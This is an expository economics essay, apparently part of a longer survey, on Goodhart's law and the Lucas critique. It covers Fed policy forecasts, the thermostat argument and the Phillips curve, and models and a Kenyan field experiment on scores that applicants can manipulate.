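The first two interventions in the table have the same total size, so total size can't explain why only one of them makes the four-year forecast unusable. Ranking them by largest monthly shock or by the modesty statistic for prices puts them in the wrong order. A central bank that limited the size of each monthly step, but not how long it kept moving in the same direction, would have little protection against this kind of forecast failure. Step size still matters when duration is fixed, because halving each step of the slow push makes the forecast usable again.

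Describing the pressure on this model therefore requires at least two numbers, one for size and one for duration. It also requires knowing how different the possible regimes are. When Leeper and Zha based the regimes loosely on American data, with average money growth of 6.4 and 9.4 per cent a year, the same slow push left beliefs unchanged. It raised prices by 19 per cent and output by 4 per cent, and the linear model forecast both almost correctly.

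The model has no threshold of pressure at which beliefs start responding. In the version with widely separated regimes, even a small push changes the odds slightly, consistent with the any-use claim, but the resulting forecast error may be far too small to matter. The two-standard-deviation threshold is a convention for deciding when to worry.

### The Fed's choices in the 1990s

To apply the statistic to the Fed, Leeper and Zha used monthly data from 1959 to 1998 to estimate a vector autoregression, a set of equations that relates each variable to past values of all the variables. The variables were output, consumer prices, unemployment, the money stock, commodity prices and the federal funds rate (the short-term interest rate that the Fed steers).

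In September 1990 the funds rate was 8.20 per cent. Holding it there for four years would have been very immodest, with statistics of −7.09 for output, −4.51 for prices and 6.69 for unemployment. Keeping the rate fixed would have required increasingly unusual decisions, even though it sounds cautious, because the Fed normally moves the rate as the economy changes.

The choices actually under discussion were much smaller. At the Fed's meeting in October 1990, some officials feared a recession and others feared inflation. Leeper and Zha compared the path that the funds rate then took, down to 6.91 per cent by January, with a tighter one that rose to 8.95 per cent. Both were modest, and no statistic exceeded 1.49 in size. The forecasts nevertheless differed considerably:

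| Forecast made from September 1990 | Actual path | Tighter path |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that output falls in 1991 | 27% | 53% |
| Chance of inflation below 5½% in both 1992 and 1993 | 36% | 57% |

The Fed's rate increases in early 1994 were modest too. It raised the funds rate by one percentage point between January and May, but much of this was its usual response to economic conditions, and no statistic exceeded 0.53. The rise lowered the model's inflation forecast with little loss of output.

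An intervention can therefore be large enough to matter to the Fed and still fall within the range of its past behaviour. This is good evidence against the idea that any useful change in monetary policy must invalidate the model used to forecast its effects. But the sizeable effects are forecasts from the same linear model, and although a low statistic is a reason to trust these forecasts, it does not show that they came true.

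### Announcements

The Fed can also change beliefs through what it says. In their working paper, Leeper and Zha noted that a credible announcement of a new regime might change expectations greatly while having little direct effect, and they left such cases out. The Bank of England published the reforms that disrupted its M3 equation months before they took effect, so a check based on past policy shocks might have given no warning.

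Harrison (2014), in *Estimating the effects of forward guidance in rational expectations models*, extended the framework to forward guidance, in which a central bank announces the likely future path of its interest rate. Standard models of forward-looking households and firms forecast implausibly large booms from such promises. Harrison, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated one on American data from 1984 to 2008 and asked how often the Fed's usual conduct would produce effects as unusual as those of each announcement:

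| Announced path of the funds rate | Probability under usual conduct |
|---|---|
| 0.25 points below forecast for one year | 0.73 |
| Held at 0.125% for one year | 0.0008 |
| Held at 0.125% for two years | effectively 0 |
| Held at 0.125% for three years | effectively 0 |

The model forecast that the two-year promise would raise inflation by 4 percentage points and output by a peak of about 6 per cent. Harrison argued that nobody should trust these figures, because people who heard such a promise might well conclude that the regime had changed. When he allowed only modest announcements, the forecast effects were much smaller.

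Whether a promise counts as modest in Harrison's analysis depends on the analyst's choices as well as on the announcement. The table's verdicts are based on output growth and inflation in the first quarter. If the promises are judged after four quarters instead, the one-year promise passes for several combinations of variables and the two-year promise passes for one. The one-year promise also passes in a model estimated only on data from 1996 onwards. If announcements can also shape expectations of interest rates after the promised period, the probabilities rise to 0.037 for the one-year promise and 0.012 for the two-year promise. An extreme promise still fails most of these tests.

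### How often the critique appears in data

Many economists have doubted that the Lucas critique matters much in practice. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, in *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, describe how Keynesian economists of the 1970s and 1980s rejected it as a general principle and treated its importance as an empirical question. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. As a counterexample, they tested British money demand and found that its coefficients stayed the same when policy changed.

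Estimates of the Fed's behaviour show changes over the decades, particularly a stronger response to inflation from around 1980, yet simple models based on past data have often looked stable. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, suggests this may be because the policy changes were small or because the equations respond only weakly to them. To check, he simulated data from economies in which people look ahead and the Fed's rule changes by about as much as the historical estimates suggest. He then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data. Its coefficients changed, but usually by too little for a statistical test to detect. An earlier study by Jesper Lindé found significant shifts, but Rudebusch considers its model and monetary policy rules less realistic.

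Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, blame the usual tests, which assume that an equation's random errors are equally variable before and after the change in policy. But the stronger response to inflation could itself have made the economy calmer, and a fall in the size of the errors makes it harder for these tests to detect a change in the coefficients. After correcting for this, Lubik and Surico found that the critique did matter, both in simulated data and in American data from around 1980.

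Lubik and Surico's work weakens the earlier evidence of stability, including Ericsson and Irons's example, which relied on a kind of test that Lubik and Surico criticise. It weakens Leeper and Zha's conclusion about routine decisions less, because the policy change around 1980 was one of the largest in the Fed's post-war history. Rudebusch's point that a coefficient can change by too little to matter still applies, however good the test is.

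Many economists responded to Lucas by building models of people's aims and expectations, in the hope that these would stay the same when policy changed. These models may have the same problem. Hurtado, an economist at the Bank of Spain, estimated a standard model of this type as if forecasters had been using it in real time during the 1970s. Its supposedly stable parameters, including those for people's habits and willingness to work, would also have shifted markedly.

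## Thermostats and the Phillips curve

Lucas's argument depends on people changing their behaviour when policy changes. A statistical relationship can also disappear while everybody behaves as before, because somebody is using it successfully for control. The American economist Milton Friedman gave the standard illustration in an interview in 2000. In a room with heating but no thermostat, burning more fuel goes with higher temperatures. With a thermostat, the system burns more fuel on cold days to keep the room at the same temperature, so the correlation between fuel and room temperature is zero even though the fuel still heats the room as well as before.

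### From stabilisation policy to the thermostat

The argument is older than its name. Economists first used it against Friedman, who had studied how changes in money lined up with booms and slumps. In 1963, Kareken and Solow imagined a Federal Reserve that offset every disturbance and kept economic activity perfectly steady. An observer using Friedman's method would see money rise and fall while activity stayed level, and would wrongly conclude that monetary policy had no effect. Rowe (2002), in *How to Improve Inflation Targeting at the Bank of Canada*, quotes their passage and traces how later economists responded to it.

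*The Correlation between Targets and Instruments* (Peston 1972) extended the argument to the imperfect control of real governments, which cannot foresee every disturbance. In its model, output depends on last period's output and government spending, plus random shocks that the government sees only after they hit. A government that keeps output as steady as it can will offset everything predictable, so only new shocks move output. These shocks are uncorrelated with spending, because the government chose it before they arrived. Goodhart cited this result in 1975, the year he stated his law.

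Rowe later retold the argument on a blog as "Milton Friedman's thermostat", which Henry Farrell quotes in the Washington Monthly. A passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a skilled driver on a hilly road. The pedal and the road both go up and down, but the speed stays the same, so the passenger could conclude that neither pedals nor hills affect speed. If the driver instead presses the pedal too lightly on each hill, the car slows whenever the pedal goes down, and the passenger may decide that pressing the pedal slows the car. Farrell applies this to election campaigns, where a tactic may coincide with defeat because it was the best response to a bad situation.

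### A worked example

Let y be how far a room is from the desired temperature, d the effect of the weather and u the effect of the heating, so that

y = u + d.

One extra unit of heating always raises the temperature by one unit. The weather has a variance of 1. The controller sets

u = −kd + e,

where k is the share of the weather's effect that the controller tries to cancel, and e is accidental variation, such as a careless hand on the dial, with a variance of 0.01. Here k measures the pressure.

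Suppose an observer records only heating and temperature, and fits a straight line. The slope is the covariance of u and y divided by the variance of u. Since u has variance k² + 0.01 and its covariance with d is −k,

slope = 1 − k / (k² + 0.01), and variance of y = (1 − k)² + 0.01.

| Pressure k | Slope of temperature on heating | Variance of temperature | Share of that variance the weather predicts |
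|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 0.1 | −4.00 | 0.82 | 99% |
| 0.5 | −0.92 | 0.26 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 2.26 | almost 100% |

Cancelling a tenth of the weather's effect reverses the observed relationship between heating and room temperature, and makes the room steadier. At that setting, each extra unit of heating comes, on average, with weather that is five units colder, so the room ends up four units colder. Heating appears to cool the room because the controller uses it when the room is already cold.

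The slope is near zero both when the controller does almost nothing and when it works perfectly. At k = 2.5 the controller overreacts so much that the room's temperature varies more than it would with no control, yet the slope has the right sign again.

The slope reverses at such a small k because the controller's accidental variation is small. If e had a variance of 1, the slope at k = 0.1 would be 0.90, close to the true value. Light use therefore ruins this relationship only when the accidental variation in heating is small compared with the variation in the weather.

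The last column shows how well the weather, which the controller responds to, predicts the room's temperature. This predictive power falls as soon as control begins, as the any-use claim requires, but at k = 0.1 it falls by about a fifth of a percentage point. It disappears only when control is almost perfect, and by then the room's temperature is at its steadiest.

Rowe used the signs of such correlations to judge policy, although Peston had thought them "no help at all" for this. If the room is still warmer in warm weather, the controller is reacting too little to the weather, and if the room is colder, it is reacting too much. Rowe applied this test to the Bank of Canada, which aimed to keep inflation at 2 per cent about two years ahead. Over roughly a decade, the Bank had reacted about right on average, but too strongly to some indicators and too weakly to others. An indicator with no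 remaining correlation might be useless, or the Bank might already be using it perfectly, so a central bank that dropped every such indicator could lose its best ones.

Rowe also reinterprets Goodhart's law in this light, and credits the idea to the economist John Chant. On this reading, even if a relationship survives being used for control, an economist looking at the data will think it has vanished.

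### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

The thermostat argument explains why a real effect might not show up as a correlation, but it can't show that the effect is real. A car's speed would also stay steady if neither the pedal nor the hills affected it. Anyone who defends a policy by citing the lack of a correlation is assuming the causal link in question.

*The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003) compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to a room with a fairly good one. The Fed held money growth to 3.2 per cent a year while velocity rose between 1988 and 1997, then let money grow by 7.5 per cent a year while velocity fell, and inflation stayed low. But velocity is income divided by money, so when income grows steadily, faster money growth lowers velocity whether or not money influences income. The figures are therefore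 consistent with either a working thermostat or one that is not connected to the heating.

An experiment can supply the separate evidence that the causal link needs. Rowe, in a post quoted by Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, suggests that somebody who doesn't know which way a steering wheel works should take a car to an open field and turn the wheel at random. In the worked example, e is like a series of these random turns. An observer who could see e and compared temperature with e alone would find a slope of exactly 1 at every value of k, because e is unrelated to the weather.

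Central banks don't run such experiments on purpose, so economists look for changes in interest rates that were not responses to the economy. Furlanetto and Lepetit (2024), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, point out that these changes are small because central banks try to base every decision on the state of the economy. The resulting estimates are therefore imprecise.

Another approach is to measure the disturbance as well as the control. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021), an online exercise, shows that regressing indoor temperature on both outdoor temperature and heating recovers their true effects, provided control is imperfect. Rowe is less optimistic about doing this for a central bank. What looks like a random error in the bank's decisions may be a response to information that the economist doesn't have, which would bias the estimates. The regression should work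 for a householder who sets the heating carelessly, but Rowe's worry is more serious for a central bank because it employs hundreds of people to find information.

### Inflation control and the Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the tendency for inflation to be higher when unemployment is low. Economists often replace unemployment with the output gap, the amount by which output exceeds its sustainable level, which makes the expected slope positive. Central banks use the curve to forecast inflation and to judge how much output they must give up to reduce inflation. In the decades before the COVID-19 pandemic, the correlation weakened sharply, and many economists wondered whether the curve had flattened or disappeared.

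McLeay and Tenreyro argued in 2019 that successful policy would produce the same pattern with the curve intact. A small model shows why. Let π be inflation's distance from its target, x the output gap and s a cost shock, such as a rise in oil prices. Suppose that people expect inflation to return to target, and that the true curve is

π = κx + s.

The central bank dislikes both inflation away from target and output away from its sustainable level, and chooses x to minimise π² + λx², where λ is the weight it puts on output. It does best where

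π = −(λ/κ) x.

If κ and λ are both 0.5, this becomes π = −x. A cost shock that would have added 3 points to inflation leads the bank to push output 2 points below its sustainable level, and inflation ends 2 points above target. The bank completely offsets a surge in consumer demand, so the surge changes neither inflation nor output. Every point in the data then lies on a line with a slope of −1, although the true curve has a slope of 0.5.

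Real central banks miss some changes in demand, and the changes they miss add points along the true curve. A line fitted to a mixture of the two kinds of point can have any slope between −1 and 0.5, including zero. Furlanetto and Lepetit conclude that good policy should produce a negative correlation between inflation and the output gap, and that this correlation is not evidence that the curve has disappeared.

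Control can also change the relationship itself. *A hand on the thermostat*, an online essay, quotes Rowe's 2013 suggestion that inflation targeting had made inflation stick at 2 per cent even in recessions. If firms trust the target, they may keep raising prices by 2 per cent when demand is weak. A central bank that waits for inflation to fall before it acts would then respond too late. Lucas described this kind of change in behaviour, and it could do harm in a way that the simple thermostat does not.

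### What regional data show

The Fed sets one interest rate for the whole United States, so it can't offset a slump in a single city. Economists can therefore remove the Fed's response from the data by comparing each region's inflation and unemployment with the national averages for the same period. The interest rate is the same everywhere, so it drops out of the comparison, as do changes in national inflation expectations.

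The curve reappears in these comparisons. McLeay and Tenreyro estimated a slope of −0.38 for 1990 to 2017, so inflation was about 0.4 points lower for each extra percentage point of unemployment in a region. Fitzgerald and colleagues found −0.33 across metropolitan areas from 1977 to 2018. Hazell and colleagues found only −0.055 across states, but their measure adds up current and expected future unemployment, so the figures are not directly comparable.

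The method understates the national slope when it uses all prices, because many goods sell in a national market and local unemployment has little effect on their prices. Its estimates can also be biased if inflation behaves differently in different regions.

In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) reported a slope of −0.19 across regions of the euro area, compared with −0.01 in an earlier study of whole countries. Both studies removed developments common to the whole euro area, including the ECB's single interest rate, so removing the effect of monetary policy can't explain why the two estimates differ.

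Regional data also help to distinguish a Phillips curve hidden by successful control from one that has become flatter. Hazell and colleagues found that the American slope halved between 1978–1990 and 1991–2018, though the difference was not statistically significant. Smith, Timmermann and Wright found little change in the slope across metropolitan areas, from −0.29 before 2000 to −0.25 afterwards. Furlanetto and Lepetit report that the typical estimate is a halving since 1990, with wide uncertainty. The raw correlation declined much more. Successful control probably explains a good part of the curve's apparent disappearance. Some of the rest may be a real change, for which economists have proposed causes including global trade and workers' weaker bargaining power.

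### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

American core inflation, which excludes food and energy, peaked at 5.5 per cent in early 2022, and the euro area reached about the same level a year later. The Chicago Fed compared 2013–2019 with early 2021 to mid-2022 and found that the Phillips curve had steepened across industrialised countries.

Cerrato and Gitti found that the slope of the Phillips curve across American metropolitan areas tripled between the years before the pandemic and the period from March 2021 to August 2022. Central banks were slow to raise interest rates in 2021, and on the thermostat account a relationship should become visible again when control weakens. But weaker control can't explain this change, because comparing cities already removes the Fed's response.

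A bend in the Phillips curve is a better explanation. Pre-pandemic studies of American cities had found that inflation responds more strongly to unemployment when unemployment is very low. Firms already at full capacity can respond to extra demand only by raising prices. A straight line fitted to the quiet years would then underestimate inflation in a tight labour market, much like the extremal failures Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

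The frequency of price changes may have mattered too. *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve* (2026) models firms that change their prices more often when costs push them far from the prices they want, which makes the curve steeper. It attributes much of the euro area's inflation in 2021 and 2022 to energy prices and broken supply chains, and less to domestic demand. A steep slope from those two years is therefore hard to interpret, because costs were rising while unemployment was falling. Core inflation then dropped quickly while economic activity held up, which fading cost shocks explain more easily than a movement back along a steep curve.

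## Scores that applicants can manipulate, and a field test in Kenya

Loan applicants have a direct interest in the credit score that the lender will use and can often raise it by opening or closing accounts, whereas the firms and households that upset monetary forecasts were mostly not trying to influence a statistic. Economists have modelled such gaming of scores with a single adjustable number for the weight that a decision gives to the score, so they can compare light use with heavy use. A field experiment in Kenya then measured how people changed their behaviour when an app paid them according to how they used their phones.

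### A score with an adjustable weight

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who wants to give each applicant an allocation y, such as a credit limit, that matches a true trait η (eta), such as creditworthiness. The decision-maker can't see η, but does see a number x that the applicant can influence. The rule is

y = βx + β₀,

where β (beta) is the weight on x, and β₀ is a constant that sets the general level. Applicants know the rule and want a high y, so each of them shows

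x = η + mβγ.

Here γ (gamma) is the applicant's ability to game, which varies between people. m is the same for everybody and measures how easily people can manipulate x, or how much they have at stake. If β is zero, nobody has a reason to game, and x equals η.

The formula comes from weighing gains against costs. An applicant who raises x by b gains βb at a cost of b²/(2mγ). Each further unit costs more than the last, so the applicant stops when the next one would cost as much as it brings in, at b = mβγ. Doubling the weight β therefore doubles the gaming, because the model assumes that costs rise with the square of b.

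Suppose m is 1 and β is 0.5. An applicant with a trait of 2 and no gaming ability shows x = 2. An applicant with a trait of 1 and a gaming ability of 2 also shows x = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the decision-maker has to treat them alike.

Frankel and Kartik measure the decision-maker's loss by the average of (y − η)² and split it into two parts. *Information loss* is the error that would remain with the best linear estimate of η from the x that applicants now show. *Misallocation loss* is the additional error from choosing a y that differs from that estimate. The split distinguishes a statistic that has become less informative from one that the decision-maker is using badly.

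### What each weight costs

The arithmetic is simple if m is 1, and if η and γ are independent of each other with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best β₀ is then zero, and the error for one applicant is

y − η = β(η + βγ) − η = (β − 1)η + β²γ.

Squaring this and averaging over applicants gives

loss = (β − 1)² + β⁴.

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences between people, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming. The share of the variation in η that x explains is 1/(1 + β²).

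| Weight β | Variation in the trait that x explains | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 0.69 | 4.62 | 5.31 |

A decision-maker who studied data from before anybody had a reason to game would choose a weight of 1. The loss is then 1.00, the same as at a weight of zero, where x reveals the trait perfectly but the decision-maker ignores it. At a weight of 1, half the loss comes from the information that gaming has destroyed, and half comes from treating x as if nobody had gamed it.

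Both claims about Goodhart's law hold in this model. The any-use claim holds because the proxy becomes less informative as soon as its weight, β, rises above zero. But at low weights the information loss is only roughly β², or about 0.01 at a weight of 0.1, and the decisions improve quickly. The total loss falls from 1.00 to 0.81 as the weight goes from zero to 0.1. The strong-optimisation claim holds because more weight improves the decisions up to 0.59 and worsens them after that. They become worse than with no proxy at all only above a weight of 1.

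Whether a weight counts as light depends on m. If gaming were ten times as easy, a weight of 0.1 would leave x explaining only 50 per cent of the variation, the same as a weight of 1 in the table. The information left in x depends on the product of m and β, and a lender that knows only its own formula knows β but not m. The original weight of 1 would also do much more damage if m were 2. The loss would then be 4.00, four times the loss from ignoring the data.

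### Re-estimating the rule, and committing to a lower weight

Lenders who notice that their formula no longer works usually refit it to new data. In the example, a lender starts with a weight of 1. Applicants respond, and refitting gives a weight of only 0.50. Applicants game less at that weight, so the next refit gives 0.80, then 0.61, then 0.73. The weight settles at about 0.68, where refitting gives the same weight the lender is already using. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point. It has no misallocation loss, since the lender is making the best possible use of the x it sees.

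A weight of 0.59 is still better. At the fixed point the misallocation loss is at its minimum, so a small cut in the weight hardly raises it, while the information loss falls steadily because applicants game less. Cutting the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 reduces the information loss by 0.06 and raises the misallocation loss by 0.03. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is below every positive fixed point, whatever the correlation between trait and gaming ability.

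The lower weight is hard to maintain. Once applicants have responded to a weight of 0.59, the data support 0.74, and an analyst who looked only at those data would recommend raising it. To stay at 0.59, the lender has to commit to using less of the information than it could. A single bank in a competitive market may be unable to do this, because it would price its loans less accurately than its rivals while applicants continued to manipulate their scores in response to the market as a whole. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the fixed point as a prediction of what competing banks or colleges will do, and suggest that a government could improve on it.

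In this example the gain from commitment is modest. Re-estimation cuts the loss from 1.00 to 0.32, and commitment reduces it by only another 0.03. If trait and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is never less than about 79 per cent of the fixed point, however easy gaming is. The gain can be far larger when the two are negatively correlated, as they may be among online sellers if those with the worst products are the most willing to buy fake reviews. In an extreme case the re-estimated rule is barely better than ignoring the data, while the best committed rule is almost perfect. A negative correlation can also raise the best weight above 1, because gaming by the weakest applicants narrows the differences in x and a larger weight compensates for this.

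These results assume that gaming produces nothing of value and that the decision-maker wants to match η alone. But a college might also care about a student's skill at preparing for tests, if that skill helps in later courses. Putting more weight on the test score can make the score more informative about this skill, and Frankel and Kartik note that their result can reverse if the decision-maker cares enough about gaming ability.

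### When everybody games equally

Hennessy and Goodhart study a similar problem with many items of data and no differences in gaming ability. A statistician fits a linear rule to past data that nobody has manipulated, publishes the rule, and applies it to new people who can alter their data at a known cost. If changing item j by an amount a costs cⱼa²/2, each person changes it by βⱼ/cⱼ. The rule multiplies that change by βⱼ again, so the prediction for every person is too high by

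bias = Σ βⱼ²/cⱼ.

When all costs are equal, the bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and a cost of 1 for each item, the bias is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Halving both weights reduces it to about 0.06. Ridge regression, a common method for preventing overfitting, limits the sum of the squared weights, so it also limits this bias.

But the statistician doesn't need lower weights to get accurate predictions. Everybody's prediction is too high by the same 0.25, so subtracting 0.25 from the rule's constant term makes the predictions as accurate as they would be with clean data. Of the four outcomes that people call failure, this one is overstatement without loss of information, and a statistician who knows the costs can correct it exactly. If costs depend on the percentage by which people alter an item, people with large true values add more, so the statistician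 has to correct the slopes instead, but again no information is lost.

The applicants still lose. Manipulating the data costs each of them half the bias, and the lower constant cancels what they gain. No applicant can safely stop, because the same deduction would apply to data they hadn't inflated. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a statistician who ignores these wasted costs will put more weight on the data than a planner who counts them, so there can be a case for using less weight even when gaming destroys no information.

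A score loses information when people differ in how well they can game it. In Frankel and Kartik's formula, if gaming ability γ were 2 for everyone, the decision-maker could subtract 2mβ from each x and recover η exactly. If γ varies and the decision-maker can't see it, no single subtraction works, because a high x may belong to a strong applicant or to a skilled gamer.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) illustrate this with simulated data in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. When everybody had the same gaming ability, a rule that anticipated gaming stayed just as accurate as gaming became easier, though people put more effort into it. In another simulation, the people the decision-maker was looking for were also the ones who gamed most easily, and gaming made even an ordinary rule more accurate. This exception to the any-use claim can't arise in Frankel and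 Kartik's model, where x starts out as a perfect measure of the trait. But real measures are seldom perfect, and a person's effort to raise one may reveal something new.

### A phone app in Nairobi

The same three economists, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, tested these ideas in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) first reported the experiment, and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) revised the analysis.

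Digital credit apps in Kenya were already scoring loan applicants partly by how they used their phones. By one estimate from 2018, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from such an app. Some borrowers had learned to game the scores. One swindler used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day.

Financial regulations kept the researchers from making actual loans. They built an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location. Each week the app offered every participant a "challenge" with a cash reward. In control weeks the payment did not depend on behaviour, so the researchers could observe how people normally used their phones.

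In other weeks the app paid for one specific behaviour. For example, it might pay 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. The researchers chose the behaviour at random. They set a base rate for each behaviour and multiplied it by a number drawn at random from −2, −1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. A negative rate meant that the app deducted money each time.

Participants changed some behaviours much more than others when paid for them. They sent about 25 more texts a week for each extra cent paid per text, although the standard error of 16 makes that figure uncertain. A cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only about 0.5. Incoming calls and texts were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones, and complex measures, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day, were harder than simple counts.

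People also differed in how easily they could game the score. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their phone use as someone at the 10th. The researchers used one trait to predict this difference, whether participants described their technical skills as advanced, but most of the difference was unrelated to it.

The researchers then built two kinds of rule for predicting a person's characteristics from phone use. The ordinary rule used lasso, a standard method that selects a few useful predictors and shrinks their weights, and it assumed that behaviour would stay as it was in the control weeks. The manipulation-robust rule chose its weights after forecasting how people would respond to them. Both used at most three behaviours. The weights for predicting income, in US cents per action, were:

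| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | Robust rule | Estimated cost of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 | 0.480 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0 | −0.121 | 0.057 |

In the researchers' model, a typical person changes each behaviour by its weight in the scoring rule divided by the cost of changing it. The ordinary rule should therefore lead people to send about 11 fewer texts a week and make about 1.3 more calls. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which cost more to fake, and cuts the weight on outgoing texts by nearly three-quarters.

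### Secret and disclosed rules

In the final weeks the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it "guessed" that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income or above-median intelligence. The researchers randomly assigned people to the ordinary or the robust rule. They told some participants only which characteristic would be rewarded, and showed others the exact formula and a calculator of what different behaviour would earn.

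The table shows the prediction error averaged over all the characteristics. This error is the root mean squared difference, in dollars, between what the rule awarded people and what they should have received given their actual characteristics.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody gamed | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Model's forecast for a disclosed rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Actual error, secret rule | $3.78 | $3.71 |
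| Actual error, disclosed rule | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23 per cent and the robust rule's by about 11 per cent. When both were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11 per cent lower than the ordinary rule's. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time if the rules were equally good. The disclosed robust rule's error was still 9.3 per cent higher than that of an ordinary rule kept secret.

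The ordinary rule had the same weights whether or not people could see it, so the weights alone did not determine the damage. When people saw the formula, about three-quarters of the average changes in behaviour were in the rewarded direction, though most were too small or too variable to be statistically significant individually. Without the formula, people guessed badly which behaviours the app rewarded, and the average changes were more often in the wrong direction than the right one, so a lender that relies on secrecy depends on applicants continuing to guess badly.

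The estimated disclosure effect differs between versions of the analysis. It was 23 per cent for ordinary rules and about 8 per cent for robust ones in the 2020 version, 17 and 6 per cent in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), and 23 per cent again for ordinary rules in the 2025 version.

A check in the 2026 appendix raises a more serious doubt. It excludes people whom the app had earlier paid for one of the behaviours in the rule, since they might have had practice. Among the rest, the ordinary rule's error was $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure did not visibly increase the error. The apparent improvement may be noise, because the secret rule's figure has a standard error of $0.45, five times as large as in the full sample. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule still did better than the ordinary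 one, with an error of $4.11. Its advantage is therefore better established than the 23 per cent loss in performance from disclosure.

Björkegren and colleagues also favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed noticeably, and they acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are sensitive to manipulation. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was 5 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

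It is hard to say whether gaming caused harm in the stricter sense of making the decisions worse than they would have been with no phone data. Even before anybody had a reason to change how they used their phones, phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, and a proxy that weak can lose all its value through a small amount of gaming. A rule that ignored phones and paid everybody the same amount would have had an error of roughly $3.60 for income. The disclosed ordinary rule had an error of $3.68, with a standard error of $0.18, so it may have been worse than paying everybody the same amount, or slightly better.

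### Is the response proportional to the incentive?

The conclusion that light use does little damage assumes that people game in proportion to the weight, which quadratic costs guarantee but other costs would not. Hennessy and Goodhart also consider costs that stay low up to some amount of manipulation, then rise very steeply. In the extreme case, everybody manipulates up to that amount however small the weight is. If applicants also differed in how far they could go, the loss of information would no longer shrink towards zero as the weight fell. Suppose that, in the earlier example, each applicant added the full γ to x at any positive weight. The share of variation that x explains would then drop from 100 to 50 per cent as soon as x was used, whether the weight was 1 or 0.01. A job applicant who can add a keyword to a CV without effort may be in this position.

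A fixed cost, like the paperwork for relabelling deposits under the corset, has the opposite effect. If the incentive is too small to cover that cost, nobody games the statistic, so light use is safe.

Björkegren and colleagues used the random pay rates in Kenya to check which pattern best fit the data. They converted each behaviour and each pay rate to a common scale, pooled almost 180,000 observations, and fitted a smooth curve without assuming its shape. The curve was roughly a straight line. People responded less to deductions than to payments, but few participants faced deductions, so this part of the curve is uncertain. Björkegren and colleagues call quadratic costs "a reasonable (if imperfect) approximation".

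That judgement is fair for the range they tested. The smallest payment for a behaviour was normally an eighth of the largest, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to much weaker incentives. A small jump or threshold near zero could easily go unnoticed, particularly in a curve that averages over dozens of behaviours. The check therefore supports a gradual response over an eightfold range of payments and makes it less likely that people game fully at the slightest incentive, but it doesn't establish that the response shrinks smoothly to zero.

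The model overestimated the error for disclosed ordinary rules, forecasting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. Participants did much less damage than they would have if the manipulation costs estimated from single behaviours had carried over to complete formulas. For the robust rules, which put less weight on the easiest behaviours, the forecast of $4.02 was close to the actual $4.13. The model was better at identifying which rules were vulnerable than at predicting how badly they would fail. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that a designer may not need precise estimates of manipulation costs, as long as they are good enough to keep the rule from relying heavily on easily manipulated behaviours.

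The experiment better supports the idea that information is lost because people differ in their ability to manipulate their behaviour. The easier a behaviour was to manipulate on average, the more people differed in their ability to manipulate it, almost in proportion. When Björkegren and colleagues removed the unexplained differences in ability from their model, it ranked the errors of disclosed rules no better than a model in which nobody gamed.

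The experiment shows that people respond roughly in proportion to an incentive and that a rule designed for this response does better. It did not measure the losses in the table above, because the researchers randomised the payment for single behaviours rather than scaling all the weights of a complete rule up and down to see how its accuracy changed. The claim that accuracy suffers very little at low weights still comes from the model.

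### Deliberate underuse as mild optimisation

Machine-learning researchers use the term *mild optimisation* for methods that deliberately stop short of maximising a proxy. Frankel and Kartik's decision-maker does something similar by giving x less weight than the data support. Their economic model provides a precise reason for this restraint and a way to calculate how much is worthwhile. Ordinary statistical shrinkage also lowers weights, but it does so because a small sample might mislead, whereas Frankel and Kartik's decision-maker would still have reason to underweight x with unlimited data.

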